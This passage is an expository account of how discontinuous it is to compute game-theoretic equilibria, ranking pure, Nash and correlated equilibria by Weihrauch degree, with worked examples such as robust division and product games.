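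The condition consists of finitely many strict inequalities, so it continues to hold after any sufficiently small payoff change. Suppose the weights are scaled to add up to 1 and $\Phi(a) \le -m$ at every profile other than $a^*$. Changing each payoff by at most $d$ changes $\Phi$ by at most $2d$, so $a^*$ remains the unique coarse correlated equilibrium whenever $d < m/2$.

Sandomirskiy and Wincelberg illustrate uniqueness with two drivers on a circular road, who can pay for parking or park illegally. An inspector starts at a random location, walks round the loop and tickets the first illegally parked car. Any other offender then drives away. Suppose parking costs 1, a ticket costs 2.5 and there are three locations. If one driver parks illegally, the other can park just beyond that car on the inspector's route, where the chance of a ticket is 1/3. The expected cost is about 0.83, less than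 the fee, so paying is not a dominant action.

But two offenders always pay 2.5 in total, whereas two drivers who pay the fee pay 2. With weights of 1/2 each, $\Phi$ is −0.25 when both park illegally and −0.75 when only one does. Both paying the fee is therefore the only coarse correlated equilibrium, and it remains so if every payoff changes by less than 1/8.

The condition also holds for two-player contests over a fixed prize. One player gains whatever share of the prize the other loses, so with suitable weights $\Phi$ reduces to the sum of what each player would lose by deviating alone from $a^*$. Any strict pure equilibrium is therefore the contest's only coarse correlated equilibrium, and the players cannot use a mediator to agree on lower effort.

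If a game's only coarse correlated equilibrium is mixed, then exactly two players randomise, each between two actions, in a game like matching pennies. The game between the thief and the guard is an example when $d$ is positive. When every player has only two actions, the coarse correlated equilibria are the same as the correlated equilibria, because always playing one action gives a player the same payoff as disobeying only the recommendation to play the other.

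A small payoff change can destroy uniqueness if the mediator is more powerful. Suppose the mediator can direct the other players to punish anyone who refuses to take part. An outcome is then sustainable if it gives each player at least what they could guarantee on their own. In the parking game, the only sustainable outcome is for both drivers to pay, because each can guarantee the payoff from paying the fee. Now suppose one driver's payoff from paying falls slightly when the other parks illegally. That driver can guarantee slightly less than before, so they would accept a plan that occasionally requires them to park illegally and take the ticket. The other driver loses nothing, so there are infinitely many sustainable outcomes.

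## Ranking discontinuous problems: choosing a pure equilibrium

For all three equilibrium concepts, there are games at which every rule for selecting an equilibrium is discontinuous. In 2009 Pauly took this for granted and ranked the tasks of finding each kind of equilibrium by how discontinuous they are. One task ranks no higher than another if a method for the second, with continuous steps before and after it, can solve the first. Finding a pure equilibrium ranks lowest of the three, provided that the game has one, and adding players doesn't raise its rank.

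Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, argue that an equilibrium nobody could compute is hard to defend as the outcome of rational play, because if each player can work out their own part of an equilibrium, the players together can compute all of it. When no ordinary algorithm can solve a problem, the problem's rank helps determine whether a more permissive kind could, such as one that guesses at random or revises its answer.

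### Computing with approximate payoffs

The ranking assumes a machine that receives each payoff as Pauly's endless list of approximations, here fractions $q_0, q_1, q_2, \dots$ with $q_i$ within $2^{-i}$ of the true value. The machine writes its answer as it reads the lists, and it can't erase anything it has written. It writes a probability as a list of the same kind and an action as the action's name.

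The payoffs have to be given as fractions because, as Crook and Pauly note, a machine reading decimal digits could not even multiply by 3. After reading 0.333, it would have to choose 0 or 1 as the first digit of its answer. If the next digit is 2, the product is less than 1, and if it is 4, the product is more than 1. The 3s could also go on forever, so waiting for more digits might never settle the choice. With fractions, the machine triples each entry, reading two places ahead to keep the error small enough.

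Any function such a machine computes is continuous in the lists it reads. The machine writes each part of its answer after finitely many steps, so it has read only finitely many fractions by then. If the lists for another game begin with the same fractions, it writes the same part. Conversely, a machine can compute any continuous function of the lists if it can also read a suitable fixed, infinite table.

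This kind of continuity is weaker than having a continuous selection, because many lists describe the same payoff and the machine may give different correct answers for different lists. For example, the coordination game with bonus $t$ has no continuous selection as $t$ goes from −2 to 2, but a machine can read a fraction within 1/4 of $t$, then write (A, A) if the fraction is at most 0 and (B, B) otherwise. The answer is always an equilibrium, because (A, A) is one whenever $t \le 1$ and (B, B) is one whenever $t \ge -1$. If $t$ is 0.1, the answer depends on which fraction the machine reads.

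A machine can solve any game that has a strict equilibrium. It reads until the fractions prove that every deviation from some profile makes the deviator worse off, then writes that profile. The hard games are those where every pure equilibrium involves a tie.

### Two payoffs that may be equal

The simplest such game has one player and two actions, with payoffs $a$ and $b$. The machine must output an action whose payoff is at least as large as the other's. If the payoffs are equal, either answer is correct.

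No machine can always do this. Suppose one could, and give it two payoffs of 0, each represented by a list of zeros. It outputs an action, say the first, after reading no further than $q_k$ in either list. The fractions it has read would still be within the permitted error if the first payoff were $-2^{-k}$. The machine could therefore receive the same fractions in that game, and it would again output the first action, although the second has the higher payoff. If it outputs the second action instead, lowering the second payoff gives the same contradiction.

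The machine can still compute the best payoff, which varies continuously. It can also find an action whose payoff is within any given $\varepsilon > 0$ of the best by reading until both errors are at most $\varepsilon/2$, then picking the action with the larger fraction.

This problem was familiar in constructive mathematics, where a proof of "P or Q" has to provide a way of telling which one holds. Brattka and Gherardi (2009), in *Weihrauch Degrees, Omniscience Principles and Weak Computability*, describe two principles that go back to Brouwer and Bishop:

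- The limited principle of omniscience, or LPO, states that an endless sequence of whole numbers either contains a nonzero entry or consists only of zeros.
- The lesser limited principle, or LLPO, concerns a sequence with at most one nonzero entry. It states that the entries in the even positions are all zero or those in the odd positions are all zero.

Both are obviously true in ordinary mathematics. But finding out which alternative holds may mean reading the whole sequence.

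For real numbers, LPO is the task of deciding whether a number is zero. *Dividing by zero* (2016) also restates LLPO for real numbers, essentially as the task of naming a zero from two numbers, at least one of which is zero. This is equivalent to choosing a best action from two. Given payoffs $a$ and $b$, let $M$ be the larger. At least one of $M - a$ and $M - b$ is zero, and any zero belongs to a best action. Conversely, given numbers $x$ and $y$, at least one of them zero, let the payoffs be $-|x|$ and $-|y|$. A best action then corresponds to a zero.

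### When one problem is no harder than another

Each of these conversions is a reduction. A problem $A$ reduces to a problem $B$ if there are continuous functions $F$ and $G$ such that, for every $g$ that solves $B$,

$$w \mapsto F\bigl(w,\ g(G(w))\bigr) \quad \text{solves } A.$$

Here $w$ is the list of fractions describing an instance of $A$. The function $G$ turns $w$ into an instance of $B$, $g$ supplies an answer, and $F$ turns that answer into an answer to the original problem, using $w$ again if necessary. The solver $g$ can be arbitrarily discontinuous, but the reduction must work for all solvers and can use $g$ only once. Two problems that reduce to each other have the same degree of discontinuity.

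LLPO, for example, reduces to LPO. Given $x$ and $y$, at least one of which is zero, we use LPO to decide whether $x$ is zero. If it is, we name $x$. Otherwise, we name $y$.

If $F$ and $G$ must be computable as well as continuous, the relation is called Weihrauch reducibility, which Klaus Weihrauch introduced in the late 1980s. *Weihrauch Complexity in Computable Analysis* (Brattka, Gherardi and Pauly, 2017) explains that the continuous version is Weihrauch reducibility with access to some infinite table. Every computable function is continuous, so a computable reduction is a stronger result than a continuous one, and a proof that no continuous reduction exists also rules out a computable one. Brattka and Gherardi observe that when reductions fail, continuity is typically the reason. Pauly's 2009 paper uses continuous reductions, and *How Incomputable is Finding Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly,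 2010) strengthens the positive results by making the reductions computable.

### From two actions to n

Weihrauch generalised LLPO to MLPO$_n$, the problem of finding an all-zero sequence among $n$ infinite sequences of whole numbers, given that at least one is all zeros. Pauly proves that MLPO$_n$ has the same degree as finding a best action in a one-player game with $n$ actions.

Each sequence becomes an action in the game, and we write the list of fractions for its payoff while reading the sequence. We write 0 as long as every entry read so far is zero. If the first nonzero entry is at position $i$, we write $-2^{-i-1}$ from then on, which is close enough to 0 that the earlier fractions remain valid approximations of the payoff. The payoff is therefore 0 if the sequence is all zeros and negative otherwise, so a best action identifies a sequence of zeros.

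We turn a game into sequences, one for each action, by writing zeros until we can prove from the fractions that some other action has a higher payoff, and then writing a 1. An action's sequence therefore contains a 1 exactly when the action is not a best action.

MLPO$_n$ is thus a choice among $n$ options in which evidence can rule out a wrong option but never confirm a right one. More options make it strictly harder, as we can see by letting a machine cross out its answer and start again. With $n$ actions, the machine can output the first and move to another whenever the fractions rule out its current answer. It revises its answer at most $n-1$ times, because the fractions never rule out a best action.

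No machine can guarantee fewer than $n-1$ changes. If we start with $n$ payoffs of 0, the machine must eventually output an action. We then lower that action's payoff by an amount small enough to be consistent with the fractions read so far, and the machine must eventually output a different action. We can repeat this until only one action still has payoff 0, which takes $n-1$ changes. Brattka and colleagues note that a problem never requires more changes of mind than a problem to which it reduces. So a choice among three does not reduce to a choice between two, nor a choice among four to a choice among three.

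### Many players are no harder than one

Finding a pure equilibrium in a game with any number of players reduces to a one-player game. For each action profile $a$, let

$$v(a) = -\max_{i,\,b_i}\,\bigl[u_i(b_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(a)\bigr].$$

The value $v(a)$ is minus the most that any player could gain by deviating from $a$. It is never positive, since a player can always keep the same action, and it is 0 exactly when $a$ is a pure equilibrium. Suppose a single player picks a whole profile $a$ and receives $v(a)$. If the original game has a pure equilibrium, this player's best choices are exactly the pure equilibria. The payoffs $v(a)$ vary continuously with the original ones, because they involve only subtraction and maxima.

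In chicken, the one player chooses among four profiles, worth −1, 0, 0 and −2. The two profiles worth 0 are the game's pure equilibria. For a game with 15 players and two actions each, the one player chooses among 32,768 profiles.

Pauly reaches the same conclusion through a general criterion. A problem reduces to MLPO$_n$ exactly when $n$ closed sets cover all its possible inputs and, on each set, some continuous rule gives correct answers. Given such sets, we read the input and write a sequence for each set, with zeros until the input turns out to lie outside the set and then a 1. Solving MLPO$_n$ gives a set that contains the input, and we apply that set's rule. Conversely, if a problem reduces to MLPO$_n$, then for each $i$, the inputs that the reduction turns into an instance whose $i$-th sequence is all zeros form a closed set. On that set we can always use the answer $i$, so the reduction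 becomes a continuous rule.

For each profile, take the set of games in which that profile is a pure equilibrium. Each of these sets is closed, and there are finitely many of them, however many players the game has. The rule on each set is constant, since it always gives that set's profile. Conversely, a one-player game can be treated as a larger game in which every other player has a single action. So if games can be of any size, finding a pure equilibrium has the same degree with many players as with one.

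So a machine that can revise its answer can find a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. With $K$ profiles, it needs at most $K - 1$ revisions, though it may never be able to confirm that its current answer is final. Crook and Pauly also discuss machines that use random guesses and must eventually report any wrong guess. Such a machine can pick one of the $K$ profiles at random and report failure if the fractions prove that someone would gain by deviating, which gives it a probability of success of at least $1/K$.

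If we know that a game has exactly one pure equilibrium, an ordinary machine can find it by ruling out every other profile, even if the equilibrium is not strict. In the game between the thief and the guard at $d = 0$, the equilibrium is (T, L), in which the thief robs the vault and the guard watches it. In each of the other three profiles, some player would gain 1 by switching, so fairly rough fractional approximations of the payoffs are enough to rule them out.

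### Testing whether a pure equilibrium exists

The machine in that example relies on a guarantee that the game has a pure equilibrium. When $d$ is slightly positive, the game has none, but the machine would still rule out the same three profiles and answer (T, L).

Deciding whether a game has a pure equilibrium has the same degree as LPO, the task of deciding whether a number is zero. A pure equilibrium exists exactly when the largest of the values $v(a)$ is zero, so LPO can decide whether one exists. Conversely, we can decide whether a number $x$ is zero by setting $d = |x|$ in the game between the thief and the guard and asking whether that game has a pure equilibrium.

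A solver that finds pure equilibria whenever they exist can't perform this test. If it could, Pauly's criterion would give finitely many closed sets covering all the lists of fractions for $x$, with a continuous yes-or-no answer on each. The numbers 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on have lists that begin with more and more zeros. One of the sets contains infinitely many of these lists, and since it is closed, it also contains their limit, the all-zero list. The correct answer is "not zero" for each of these lists and "zero" for their limit, so the answer isn't continuous on that set.

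The test doesn't solve the problem of finding an equilibrium either. A machine can perform the test with at most one change of mind, by answering "zero" until the fractions show that the number isn't zero, but choosing among three actions can require two changes of mind. Neither problem reduces to the other, so some problems in the ranking are not comparable.

### Splitting a large choice into comparisons

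Pauly also proves that a choice among $n+1$ actions reduces to $n$ choices between two. Let the payoffs be $x_1, \dots, x_{n+1}$. For each $k$ from 1 to $n$, compare

$$x_k \quad \text{with} \quad \max(x_{k+1}, \dots, x_{n+1})$$

and ask for one that is at least as large as the other. Then choose the first action $k$ for which the answer is $x_k$, or the last action if there is none.

With payoffs of 5, 5 and 4, the first comparison is between 5 and 5, so either answer is correct. If the answer is $x_1$, we choose the first action. Otherwise we compare the second 5 with 4 and choose the second action, which is also a best action.

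In general, the chosen payoff is at least as large as every other. Suppose we choose action $k$. Its payoff $x_k$ is at least as large as every later one. The comparison for action $k-1$ shows that some action after $k-1$ has a payoff of at least $x_{k-1}$, and none of those payoffs exceeds $x_k$. So $x_k$ is at least $x_{k-1}$ too, and we can repeat this argument back to the first action.

Pauly's $n$ comparisons depend only on the payoffs, so we can give them all to the solver at once. This matters because a reduction may use the solver only once, and a batch of $n$ independent comparisons counts as a single use of a solver for $n$ two-way choices. A knockout tournament would also need $n$ comparisons, but we would have to know the winners of one round before setting up the next.

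Choosing among $n+1$ actions requires at least $n$ two-way choices, because it can take $n$ changes of mind, while a batch of $m$ two-way choices takes at most $m$, one for each choice. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to give each of a million actions its own label, but finding the best action takes 999,999 two-way choices. Conversely, twenty two-way choices reduce to a single choice among the $2^{20}$ possible combinations of answers.

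Finding a pure equilibrium is equivalent to making finitely many two-way comparisons at once, with no fixed limit on their number. The problems of finding Nash and correlated equilibria share a strictly higher degree, because they can require dividing by a number that may be zero.

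## Finding Nash and correlated equilibria as division by a number that may be zero

The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium are often quotients of payoffs. In matching pennies with stakes $a$ and $b$, for example, each player chooses the first action with probability $b/(a+b)$. Before a machine can divide by a number, it has to read enough approximations of that number to prove that it isn't zero. If the number is zero, the machine keeps reading and never produces any output.

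Sometimes any answer would do in that case. *Dividing by zero* gives the example of the equation $bx = a$ with $0 \le a \le b$. If $b$ is positive, the only solution is $a/b$, and if both numbers are zero, every $x$ is a solution. Robust division is the task of finding a solution between 0 and 1:

$$\text{return } \begin{cases} a/b & \text{if } b > 0,\\ \text{any number in } [0,1] & \text{if } a = b = 0. \end{cases}$$

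An ordinary machine can't do this either. If it read only zeros, it would have to write a first approximation of its answer after finitely many of them, and those zeros would also be consistent with tiny values of $a$ and $b$ with any ratio up to 1.

Robust division is at least as hard as LLPO, the task of identifying a zero among two numbers $x$ and $y$ when at least one of them is zero. Dividing $|x|$ by $|x| + |y|$ solves LLPO because the answer is 1 if $x$ is nonzero and 0 if $y$ is nonzero. So if the answer is below 1, $x$ is zero, and if it is above 0, $y$ is zero. A rough approximation of the answer is enough to establish that it is below 1 or that it is above 0.

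Robust division is no harder than LPO, the task of deciding whether a number is zero, because we can return 1/2 if $b$ is zero and divide otherwise. *Dividing by zero* shows that the two tasks would be equally hard if $a$ could be larger than $b$. Suppose we want to know whether an infinite sequence contains a nonzero entry. While we read zeros, we write zeros for both $a$ and $b$. If the first nonzero entry is at position $n$, we choose the rest of $a$ and $b$ so that both are tiny and $a/b = n$. The quotient then gives the only position we need to check. This trick fails when the quotient has to lie between 0 and 1, and robust division is then strictly easier than LPO.

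### Why no finite list of cases is enough

Finding a pure equilibrium amounts to choosing among finitely many options. Pauly proves that robust division doesn't reduce to any such choice. If it reduced to a choice among $n$ options, then $n$ closed sets would cover all the inputs, and on each set some continuous rule would give correct quotients.

Take $n + 1$ sequences of pairs that approach $(0,0)$, each with its own ratio:

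$$(a_k, b_k) = \left(\tfrac{1}{l}\,2^{-k},\ 2^{-k}\right), \qquad l = 1, 2, \dots, n+1.$$

We can write the $k$-th pair in each sequence as two lists of fractions that begin with $k$ zeros, so the lists converge to lists of zeros. Each sequence has infinitely many members in at least one of the $n$ sets. Since there are more sequences than sets, some set must contain infinitely many members of two sequences with different ratios, say 1/2 and 1/3. That set is closed, so it also contains their common limit $(0,0)$, and its rule is continuous there. But the rule returns 1/2 for the members of one sequence in the set and 1/3 for those of the other, so it can't be continuous at $(0,0)$.

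Allowing games of any size doesn't help. A reduction has to fix the size of the game after reading finitely many fractions, so it uses the same size for all pairs close enough to $(0,0)$, and the argument applies to those pairs.

Counting changes of mind would not reveal this difference. A machine that can erase its answer needs only one change of mind to divide. It writes 1/2 until the fractions show that $b$ is positive, then erases that and writes $a/b$. A choice among three actions can take two changes of mind, so it doesn't reduce to a single division. A single division doesn't reduce to that choice either.

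### Division inside a game

Pauly turns division into a game by playing matching pennies with stakes $a$ and $b - a$.

| | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| First | $a$, $-a$ | 0, 0 |
| Second | 0, 0 | $b-a$, $-(b-a)$ |

With these stakes, the formula $b/(a+b)$ for the probability of the first action becomes $(b-a)/b$. So if both stakes are positive, the column player chooses the second action with probability

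$$r = \frac{a}{b}.$$

To divide 3 by 4, for instance, we set the stakes at 3 and 1, and the column player then chooses the second action three quarters of the time.

This also holds when only one stake is zero, since the column player then always chooses the action that loses nothing. That gives $r = 0$ if $a = 0$ and $r = 1$ if $a = b$. If $a$ and $b$ are both zero, all payoffs are zero and $r$ can be anything, as robust division allows.

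Correlated equilibria give the same answer. In any two-player zero-sum game, let $w$ be the expected payment to the row player in a correlated equilibrium, and let $x$ and $y$ be the overall probabilities with which the mediator recommends each row and each column. The row player can't gain by ignoring the mediator and always playing one row, so no row earns more than $w$ against $y$. Likewise, the column player can't lower the expected payment below $w$ by always playing one column against $x$. The strategies $x$ and $y$ therefore form a Nash equilibrium, so in the division game the mediator must recommend the column player's second action with total probability $a/b$ whenever $b$ is positive.

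So finding a Nash or correlated equilibrium, even in a two-by-two zero-sum game, is at least as hard as robust division and doesn't reduce to finding a pure equilibrium.

### Several divisions at once

One division isn't enough to solve every two-by-two game. If each player's payoff depends only on their own action, finding an equilibrium involves two separate two-way choices. These can require two changes of mind, while one division requires at most one.

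To carry out several divisions with one game, Pauly combines games into a product game, in which the players play two games at the same time and add up their payoffs. An action in the product game is a pair of actions, one for each game. If $g_i$ and $h_i$ are player $i$'s payoffs in the two games, the payoff in the product game is

$$u_i\bigl((a_1, a_1'), (a_2, a_2')\bigr) = g_i(a_1, a_2) + h_i(a_1', a_2').$$

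In a Nash equilibrium of the product game, the players' overall probabilities for the first game form a Nash equilibrium of that game. Otherwise, some player could do better by changing only the first half of their action, which would leave their payoff from the second game unchanged. The same is true of correlated equilibria, since a player who is recommended a pair of actions could disobey only the first half.

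For example, a product of two division games with stakes (1, 1) and (3, 1) computes 1/2 and 3/4 together. The column player has four actions, one for each pair of choices in the two games. In every equilibrium, that player chooses the second action with probability 1/2 in the first game and 3/4 in the second. The probability of choosing both second actions can vary. It is 3/8 if the choices are independent, and 1/2 if the column player always chooses the second action in the second game when doing so in the first. We can still recover each quotient by adding the probabilities of the two pairs that include the second action in that game.

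A product of zero-sum games is also zero-sum, so any finite number of divisions can be done by solving one zero-sum game. With twenty divisions, each player has $2^{20}$ actions, or about a million, but the degree of discontinuity does not measure the game's size.

### From games back to divisions

Pauly also proves the converse for two players: finitely many robust divisions, all done at once, are enough to find a Nash equilibrium.

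First we choose which actions the players may use. For a set $I$ of rows and a set $J$ of columns, we consider the games with a Nash equilibrium in which the players use only actions from $I$ and $J$, and every action in $I$ and $J$ is a best response. These games form a closed set, because the conditions are equations and weak inequalities and the probabilities lie between 0 and 1. Every game has a Nash equilibrium, so these closed sets cover all games. There are finitely many pairs $(I, J)$ (49 in a three-by-three game), so finding a suitable pair reduces to two-way choices, which reduce to divisions.

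Once we know $I$ and $J$, the remaining conditions are linear. If $A$ is the row player's payoff table and $y$ the column player's strategy, they require

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,y_j = \sum_j A_{i'j}\,y_j \ge \sum_j A_{kj}\,y_j \quad \text{for } i, i' \in I \text{ and } k \notin I,$$

and similar conditions hold for the row player's strategy.

Pauly solves these conditions by Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time. Suppose we need $v \ge w$ and $2v + w \le 1$. The first condition gives $v$ the lower bound $w$, and the second gives it the upper bound $(1-w)/2$. A suitable $v$ exists if $w \le (1-w)/2$, which means $w \le 1/3$. If we choose $w = 1/4$, then $v$ can be anything from $1/4$ to $3/8$.

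To get each bound on $v$, we divide by the coefficient of $v$, which may be zero. A condition with a zero coefficient doesn't restrict $v$ and should be ignored, but a machine can't identify these conditions. Robust division returns an arbitrary number for them, which could make the answer wrong. Suppose the conditions are $v \ge 1/2$ and $0 \cdot v \le 0$, and the solver returns 0 for 0/0. If we apply the first bound and then the second, we lower $v$ to 0 and violate the first condition.

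Pauly avoids this by applying the bounds in order of the size of their coefficients, smallest first. In the example, the meaningless bound lowers $v$ to 0, and then the genuine bound raises it to 1/2. In general, zero coefficients come first in this order, so all the meaningless bounds are applied before the genuine ones. Each genuine bound then corrects the value left by the earlier bounds. This correction can't violate an earlier genuine bound, because all the conditions have a common solution. Ordering the coefficients takes only finitely many two-way comparisons, and if two are equal, either order works.

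The value chosen for one variable affects the bounds on the next, but a reduction can use the solver only once. Pauly therefore rearranges the calculation so that every numerator and denominator is a polynomial in the original payoffs. The solver can then do all the divisions together, and the machine combines the results using continuous operations such as maxima and minima.

### One degree for Nash and correlated equilibria

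These reductions form a cycle. Any finite batch of divisions reduces to finding a correlated equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game. This is a special case of finding a correlated equilibrium of a general two-player game, which is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Finding a Nash equilibrium, in turn, reduces to a finite batch of divisions. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game is also part of this cycle. So for two players, Nash and correlated equilibria have the same degree of discontinuity, whether or not the game is zero-sum, and this degree is strictly above that of pure equilibria.

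The ranking by computation time is quite different. With whole-number payoffs, a cubic-time algorithm finds a pure equilibrium if there is one, and linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium, or a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game, in polynomial time. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, so researchers widely believe no efficient algorithm exists. Pauly also cites Gilboa and Zemel, who found in 1989 that most of the yes-or-no questions they considered were NP-hard for Nash equilibria but solvable in polynomial time for correlated ones.

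The two rankings measure different obstacles. If the payoffs are whole numbers, a machine can check whether a denominator is zero, so the difficulty is the number of steps, for example when trying exponentially many pairs $(I, J)$. If the payoffs are real numbers, a machine can never confirm that a denominator is zero, however long it runs, but trying more pairs does not raise the degree.

In Pauly's ranking, solving a game by repeatedly deleting dominated actions is strictly harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. Suppose a single player chooses between payoffs of 0 and $|x|$. The action that pays 0 survives exactly when $x$ is zero, so deletion solves LPO, the problem of deciding whether $x$ is zero. A solver for Nash equilibria can't do this. Crook and Pauly note that an ordinary machine can solve any problem that reduces to finding Nash equilibria and has only one correct answer for each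 input. LPO has only one correct answer for each input, but no ordinary machine can solve it.

For the same reason, an ordinary machine can find the Nash equilibrium of any game that is known to have only one. It divides the strategy profiles into small regions and rules out a region once it can prove that, at every profile there, some player would gain by deviating. As it makes the regions smaller, the remaining ones close in on the equilibrium. If a player gets the same payoff in all of a game's Nash equilibria, as in a zero-sum game, a machine can compute that payoff even when it can't find an equilibrium.

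### Three or more players

The reduction to divisions works for correlated equilibria with any number of players, because the obedience inequalities are always linear. But with three players, expected payoffs contain products of the other two players' probabilities, so the conditions for a Nash equilibrium are polynomial. Pauly wrote in 2009 that the reduction extends directly to more than two players, but Crook and Pauly treat the degree of finding a Nash equilibrium with three or more players as unsettled.

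A two-player game with rational payoffs always has a Nash equilibrium with rational probabilities. *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities* (Orzech and Rinard, 2026) proves that for every $n \ge 4$ there is an $n$-player game with whole-number payoffs whose only Nash equilibrium has probabilities that cannot be written using only whole numbers, arithmetic and roots such as square or cube roots. With four players, each probability is a root of a polynomial of degree 9. Because each of these games has only one equilibrium, a machine can still approximate the probabilities as closely as we like.

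Crook and Pauly prove that finding roots of polynomials in one variable takes only finitely many robust divisions, so complicated roots don't by themselves make a problem more discontinuous. If a polynomial is known not to be zero everywhere, a machine can compute a finite list of numbers that includes all its roots in a bounded interval. The difficulty is that all the coefficients might be zero, in which case every number is a root. The equation $bx = a$ has the same difficulty when $a$ and $b$ may both be zero.

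The polynomials for a game have several variables, so Crook and Pauly adapt cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which eliminates the variables one at a time and then restores them one at a time by finding roots. Their version allows for every possible degree of each polynomial instead of testing whether coefficients are zero, as the usual version does. It therefore produces a longer list of candidates, at least one of which is a solution. A first round of divisions produces this list, and a second round chooses a candidate that is never ruled out, however much of the input is read.

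This gives an upper bound on the degree: finitely many divisions, where later ones may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Two-player games give the lower bound, since they need finitely many divisions done all at once. *Dividing by zero* proves that two rounds of divisions are strictly more powerful than one, but that further rounds add nothing. We can therefore find a Nash equilibrium of a game with many players by solving at most two two-player games. We compute the first from the original game, use any equilibrium of it to construct the second, and use any equilibrium of the second to recover an equilibrium of the original.

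It remains open whether one two-player game is always enough. Crook and Pauly, who last revised their paper in February 2024, find it very plausible that one is enough but have no proof. If one is not always enough, then finding a Nash equilibrium is strictly more discontinuous than finding a correlated one in games with enough players, and the next question would be how many players that takes.

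### Solving games by guessing

The upper bound implies that less restricted machines can find Nash equilibria with any number of players. A machine that can erase its answer needs to revise it only finitely many times, and Crook and Pauly can bound the number of revisions using the number of players and actions. As with pure equilibria, the machine may never be able to confirm that its current answer is final.

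A Las Vegas algorithm, which guesses at random but must eventually report any wrong guess, can also divide $a$ by $b$. One such algorithm tosses a coin until the first head, then reads one fraction from each list for every toss. If these fractions prove that $b$ is positive, it writes $a/b$. Otherwise it writes 1/2, and reports failure if later fractions prove that $b$ is positive.

This works with positive probability for every input, but the probability shrinks as $b$ does. When $b = 1/1000$, the machine may need to read 11 fractions, which happens in fewer than one in 1,000 attempts. Tossing the coin differently could improve the odds for some values of $b$, but Crook and Pauly report that no Las Vegas algorithm for robust division has a positive lower bound on its success rate that works for all inputs. Such a bound can't even be computed separately for each input. For pure equilibria,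 by contrast, guessing one of $K$ profiles succeeds with probability at least $1/K$.

We can guarantee a minimum success rate if we let the machine fail without reporting it. The machine tosses a fair coin to guess whether $b$ is zero. If it guesses that $b$ is positive, it searches for a proof and then writes $a/b$. If it guesses that $b$ is zero, it starts writing 1/2, but stops if it finds that $b$ is positive. One of the two guesses always leads to a correct answer, so the machine succeeds at least half the time. But if it wrongly guesses that $b$ is positive, it searches forever, and we can't distinguish this from a search that is about to succeed. Crook and Pauly prove that a random method for finding Nash equilibria can also have a known lower bound on its success rate or report all its failures, but not both.

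### Games that go on forever

*Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games* (Le Roux and Pauly, 2014) studies games in which players take turns choosing 0 or 1 forever. The outcome depends on the whole sequence of moves.

In the simplest discontinuous case, the first player wins if certain finite sequences of moves never occur. Deciding who wins has the degree of LPO. If the second player can force a win, they can do so within some fixed number of moves, and a machine will eventually find the proof. If the first player can force a win, the machine may never confirm it. Finding a winning strategy can require infinitely many two-way choices at once, because at every turn the first player must find a move that won't lead to defeat later. Pauly's 2009 paper shows that this is strictly harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a finite two-player game.

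Equilibrium concepts that are equivalent in some games can also have different degrees. Le Roux and Pauly consider two players with opposite preferences over finitely many outcomes. Finding a Nash equilibrium takes finitely many additional LPO tests. Finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players must also choose well in positions they never reach, takes infinitely many.

They show this with a game in which the first player can keep moving right forever, for a payoff of 1. If the first player turns off at stage $n$, they choose between a certain payoff of 1/2 and playing another game $G_n$, which pays 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In a Nash equilibrium the first player can keep moving right, and what they would have done after turning off doesn't matter. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, they must plan to play $G_n$ exactly when they can win it, so the equilibrium reveals who wins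 each of the infinitely many games $G_n$.

Le Roux and Pauly see the gap between naming a winner and finding a winning strategy as a reason to doubt that winning strategies, or Nash equilibria, are suitable solutions for infinite games. They add that one could also dismiss such games as unrealistic.

### Do players have to be able to compute an equilibrium?

That doubt rests on the principle that players should be able to compute, at least jointly, whatever a theory predicts they will play. The principle raises more serious problems for infinite games than for finite ones. Crook and Pauly describe a three-round game by Rabin (1957) where each move is a whole number of any size. A machine can determine who won any completed play, and the second player has a winning strategy, but no machine can carry out any such strategy.

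By contrast, if a machine can compute a finite game's payoffs to any accuracy, some ordinary program computes an equilibrium of that game. A machine can find the equilibrium by revising its answer finitely many times, and after the last revision it behaves like an ordinary machine. But no single program works for all games. A player with the right program can follow the equilibrium, but may have no way to work out from the payoffs which program is right.

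Le Roux and Pauly consider relaxing the principle so that players need only converge to a solution. Finite games meet this weaker requirement because a machine can revise its answer until it settles on an equilibrium, so the relaxed principle gives no reason to prefer pure equilibria to Nash equilibria in these games.

Another reply is that players need only find an approximate equilibrium, which an ordinary machine can do. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, the machine reads every payoff to within $\varepsilon/4$ and searches for an $\varepsilon/2$-approximate equilibrium of the game with those rounded payoffs. By the $2d$ bound, the result is an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of the true game. The search always ends, though it may take a long time.

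However, the answer may depend on which approximations the machine reads, and this matters if the players compute separately. In the coordination game with bonus $t$, suppose each player reads a fraction within 1/4 of $t$ and plays A if that fraction is at most 0 and B otherwise. If $t$ is 0, the row player may read −0.1 and choose A while the column player reads 0.1 and chooses B. Each has correctly computed part of an equilibrium, but their choices don't match, so both get 0, and either could get 1 by switching.

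No algorithm can prevent this for every $t$ from −2 to 2 if $\varepsilon < 1/8$. An algorithm whose answer depended only on the payoffs would compute a continuous selection of $\varepsilon$-approximate Nash equilibria, and this game has none. The players could avoid the problem by agreeing to use the same list of fractions, but they would then need shared data as well as the ability to compute.

A machine can compute an approximate correlated equilibrium by taking the weighted average of the equilibria of nearby grid games. Two players who read different approximations would then arrive at the same distribution, to any accuracy they like, but they would still need a mediator to draw an action profile from it.

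## Why most finite games have stable equilibria

A small change in payoffs can make an equilibrium vanish only if the game's original payoffs satisfy some exact equation, such as a tie between two actions. Most games satisfy no such equation, and in those games every Nash equilibrium moves smoothly when the payoffs change slightly.

### Regular equilibria

In a Nash equilibrium, each player is indifferent among the actions they use. A player who uses $m$ actions has $m-1$ free probabilities, since the probabilities add up to 1, and $m-1$ indifference conditions, each comparing one action with a fixed reference action. So there are as many equations as unknowns. We can write the equations as $F(s, u) = 0$, where $s$ lists the free probabilities and $u$ the payoffs. The Jacobian $D_sF$ is the square matrix of partial derivatives of $F$ with respect to the free probabilities, and it is nonsingular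 if its determinant is not zero.

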